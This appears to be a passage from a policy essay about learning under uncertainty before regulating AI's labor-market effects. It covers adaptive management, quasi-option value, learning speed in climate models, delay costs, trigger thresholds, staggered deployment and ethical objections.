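The record of adaptive management is poor. *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems* (Walters, 1997) reports that only seven of the 25 planning exercises Walters had joined led to large experiments, and only two of those had adequate controls and replication. In another seven cases, the organizations kept collecting data and building more detailed models instead. Other obstacles were the cost and risk of experiments, officials and researchers protecting existing programs, and conflicts over which species to favor.

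Ten years later, little had changed. In *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, Walters (2007) counts more than 100 attempts at adaptive management, most of which never produced an experiment. Walters blames most of the failures on too little money for monitoring, decision makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a lack of people willing to lead. A project to estimate AI's effects could easily end the same way, improving its filter every year without any decision depending on it.

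### What waiting is worth

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that preserving a natural area has extra value if people may later learn what it is worth, because development would be permanent. The OECD also credits Claude Henry, who published on the concept in the same year.

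Suppose that a government agency could replace its caseworkers with AI (all the numbers are invented). Doing so has a 70% chance of saving $10 billion and a 30% chance of causing $20 billion of harm, because the staff would be gone and nobody could rebuild the service. Adopting now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = $1 billion on average. If waiting a year would reveal which case is true and cost $2 billion in lost savings, waiting is worth 0.7 × (10 − 2) = $5.6 billion. But if the agency could reverse a failure for a total loss of $3 billion, adopting now would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 3 = $6.1 billion, so it would be better than waiting.

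The same reasoning can count against regulation. As the OECD points out, the losses a policy causes can be irreversible too. If a ban on medical AI leads to deaths, repealing it won't undo them.

Expecting to learn more later doesn't always favor caution now. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gave a condition under which expecting better information leads people to keep more options open. When that condition isn't met, people may take less care now because they expect to correct course later. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2005) found that expecting to learn favors caution in more cases than economists had recognized, but that this can fail when people strongly prefer steady consumption over time.

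A climate model shows how large the opposite effect can be. In *Learning and Climate Feedbacks*, Kelly and Tan (2013) calculated how far a planner should cut emissions as insurance against a very sensitive climate. A planner who could never learn would set emissions 38% lower than one who knew the climate's sensitivity. The reduction would be only 19% for a planner who expected to learn, even though greenhouse gases are difficult to remove.

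### How long learning took in climate models

Climate policy is a useful comparison because it also involves an uncertain feedback, noisy yearly data and harm that is hard to undo. David Kelly and Charles Kolstad estimated in 1999 that learning about the ocean's heat capacity would take about 90 years. *The Climate Change Learning Curve* found that with two uncertain parameters, learning might take thousands of years.

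Kelly and Tan agree that learning the climate's sensitivity precisely is slow, and estimate that it takes 50 to 100 years. But they argue that a planner mostly needs to rule out the worst cases, which takes about 17 years on average. Moderate temperatures are evidence against extreme sensitivity, so the worst cases become implausible long before the true value is known precisely. Ruling them out takes longer if the climate is very sensitive.

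*Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier, 2025) used data assimilation to study how quickly new observations would reduce uncertainty about warming. The study simulated observations for 2020 to 2050 and estimated two quantities: the warming when steadily rising carbon dioxide has doubled, and the eventual warming centuries later. With typical true values, thirty years of data narrowed the range for the first by 65% and for the second by 42%. But if the true eventual warming was about 5°C, the estimate was still 16% off at the end of the century, and its range was 2.9°C wide. This most dangerous case was the hardest to learn, largely because the deep ocean responds slowly.

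The three-variable model behaves similarly. If the true growth factor is 1.00, one year of readings from all three indices would typically multiply the odds against a factor of 1.10 by about 39, but the odds against 1.02 by only 1.2. A filter could therefore rule out a very fast loop long before it could distinguish a slow loop from no loop. A second unknown slows learning here too, as the unknown constant in the influence equation did in the earlier estimates of *b*.

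### What delay costs in Chen's model

Learning is only part of the delay, since a government also needs time to respond. Chen simulated government responses in an economy where AI capability grows by 20% a year. If large transfers to households, at a rate of 0.10, begin after half a year, the labor share stays above 40%. If the rate is 0.03 and the delay is more than two years, the labor share falls by more than 40%. With no response, it falls towards zero.

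The comparison changes both the size and the speed of the response, so it doesn't show how much speed alone matters. Chen also reports that the crisis deepens roughly linearly with the delay, and more steeply when transfers are small. A simple calculation shows why delay matters. If the labor share falls by two points a year and transfers make up for the fall as it stood two years earlier, households are always four points short, and the gap widens if the fall accelerates.

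But the simulation is weak evidence about magnitudes. The printed equation for the labor share has no term for transfers, so the main text doesn't explain how transfers hold the share up. And growth of 20% is well below Chen's threshold for an explosive decline, so by that equation the labor share should settle above zero even without a response.

Chen's estimates of how long different responses take are more useful:

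| Response | Delay |
|---|---|
| Existing unemployment insurance and progressive taxes | 0 to 0.5 years |
| Interest rates and other monetary policy | 0.1 to 0.5 years |
| New transfers and taxes | 1 to 3 years |
| Retraining, shorter working weeks and new labor institutions | 3 to 10 years |

The fastest responses are the ones that already exist. Chen notes that the responses which address the cause of displacement are the slowest.

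### A threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability that the loop is growing, *C* the cost of acting if it is fading, and *L* the extra harm from not acting if it is growing. Acting is better on average when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose that unnecessary restrictions would cost $20 billion, including the lost benefits of AI, and that failing to stop a growing loop would cost $180 billion (both figures are invented). The government should then act if the probability that the loop is growing is above 20/(20 + 180) = 10%. With independent priors for the couplings, the three-variable model starts with a probability of 43%, so the government should act before it has any data. If the two costs were equal, the threshold would be 50%, and the prior alone would not justify acting.

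This formula compares acting now with never acting, but the government could also wait. Suppose that the growth factor is either 1.02 or 0.98, with a 43% chance of the higher value, and that the government could decide after five years of readings from all three indices. If the loop is fading, there is a 66% chance that *p* will have dropped below 10%, which would save the $20 billion. If the loop is growing, there is a 2% chance that *p* will have dropped below 10% anyway, and the government will wrongly dismiss the loop. On average, waiting therefore saves 0.57 × 0.66 × 20 = $7.5 billion, and wrong dismissals cost about $1.8 billion. This leaves a net benefit of $5.7 billion before counting harm from the delay itself, so waiting is worthwhile only if the delay would do less than about $13 billion of harm when the loop is growing.

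Whether the government can wait five years before acting depends on how long its response takes. If the index grows by a factor of 1.02 a year, it would be at 1.10 after five years and would reach 1.3 in another eight. A law that takes three years would still take effect before then. A labor market reform that takes ten years would arrive about two years too late, so the government would have to start it now.

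All of this assumes *p* is right, but a model with a missing equation can put *p* close to 100% even when the loop isn't growing. The government should therefore average *p* over several different models and compare that average with the threshold.

### Triggers and staggered deployment

A legislature can shorten the delay by passing the response in advance and letting a published indicator trigger it. The longer the response takes, the lower the trigger must be. For a response that takes three years, the trigger would have to be 1.23 with a growth factor of 1.02, and 1.12 with a growth factor of 1.05. With a growth factor of 1.10, the response would have to start before the index reached 1. But if the law were already in place and took only three months to apply, a trigger of 1.27 would be early enough even with a growth factor of 1.10.

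Existing proposals do not go this far. Some of Chen's eleven predictions have failure conditions dated 2028. These conditions define when a prediction counts as wrong, but no policy depends on them.

A trigger could fire when the first release of the labor share is at least one point below the first release a year earlier. If each release is typically revised by 0.3 points, a true fall of half a point would set off the trigger about 12% of the time. Requiring two such readings in a row would cut this to about 1.4% if the errors were independent, but would delay action by another quarter. The labor share actually fell by about 0.9 points over the year to the third quarter of 2026, close to the one-point threshold, and there was little evidence that AI was the main cause. The response to a trigger based on the labor share alone should therefore be mild, such as extending unemployment insurance,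 while tighter limits on AI should depend on other indicators too.

Governments can also stagger deployment so that some regions adopt AI for a given use before others. Chen suggests phased rollouts in finance, health care administration and legal services, mainly to slow displacement, but they would also allow comparisons. If early deployment raised displacement from 1.0 to 1.2 in 50 districts while 50 others waited, one year of data would give a standard error for *b* of 0.064. Five years would reduce it to 0.029, making the estimate about as precise as the prior. A useful comparison therefore needs many districts and a delay of several years.

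### Objections

Companies could manipulate a trigger, for example by describing AI layoffs as ordinary restructuring. If they made one index look 0.15 lower than it was, a trigger set at 1.20 would fire only when the true value reached 1.35, after the point of no return. If the trigger used the average of the three indices and companies could distort only one of them, it would fire at a true value of 1.25. Random audits would also help, but companies would still have a strong reason to influence how statisticians define the indicators.

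More fundamentally, the loop may weaken the institutions that are supposed to respond. By the time a trigger fires, AI firms may have enough influence to get the law repealed. Passing the law and funding the regulator early makes this harder, because the firms then have to undo an existing rule rather than just block a new one. But a legislature can't fully bind its successors, so if *b* is high, the government should set its triggers lower than the formula suggests.

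Early restrictions also delay the benefits of AI, and those who lose out may never know what they missed. *C* should include this delay, which raises the threshold. The delay is also a reason to begin with measures that are easy to reverse, such as the mandatory practice that Park and colleagues simulated, or rules that expire unless the legislature renews them. However, AI firms could end expiring rules just by preventing their renewal.

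The last objection is that a government should not experiment on people without their consent. Supporters can reply that deploying AI everywhere at once also exposes people to unknown effects, and leaves no comparison group for measuring them. That is a good reason to learn from deployments that would happen anyway, but it doesn't justify imposing a risk on a district just to measure the result. A fairer procedure would let districts volunteer, choose by lottery which volunteers go first, compensate people who lose their jobs, and set stopping rules in advance.

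Public participation seems to help, but it isn't enough to produce useful evidence. In *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, Walters was not surprised that experiments designed with the people affected did well, but he cites California's marine reserves as a warning. The law there required an adaptive approach and many people helped choose the protected areas, but there was little commitment to monitoring whether any of them worked.
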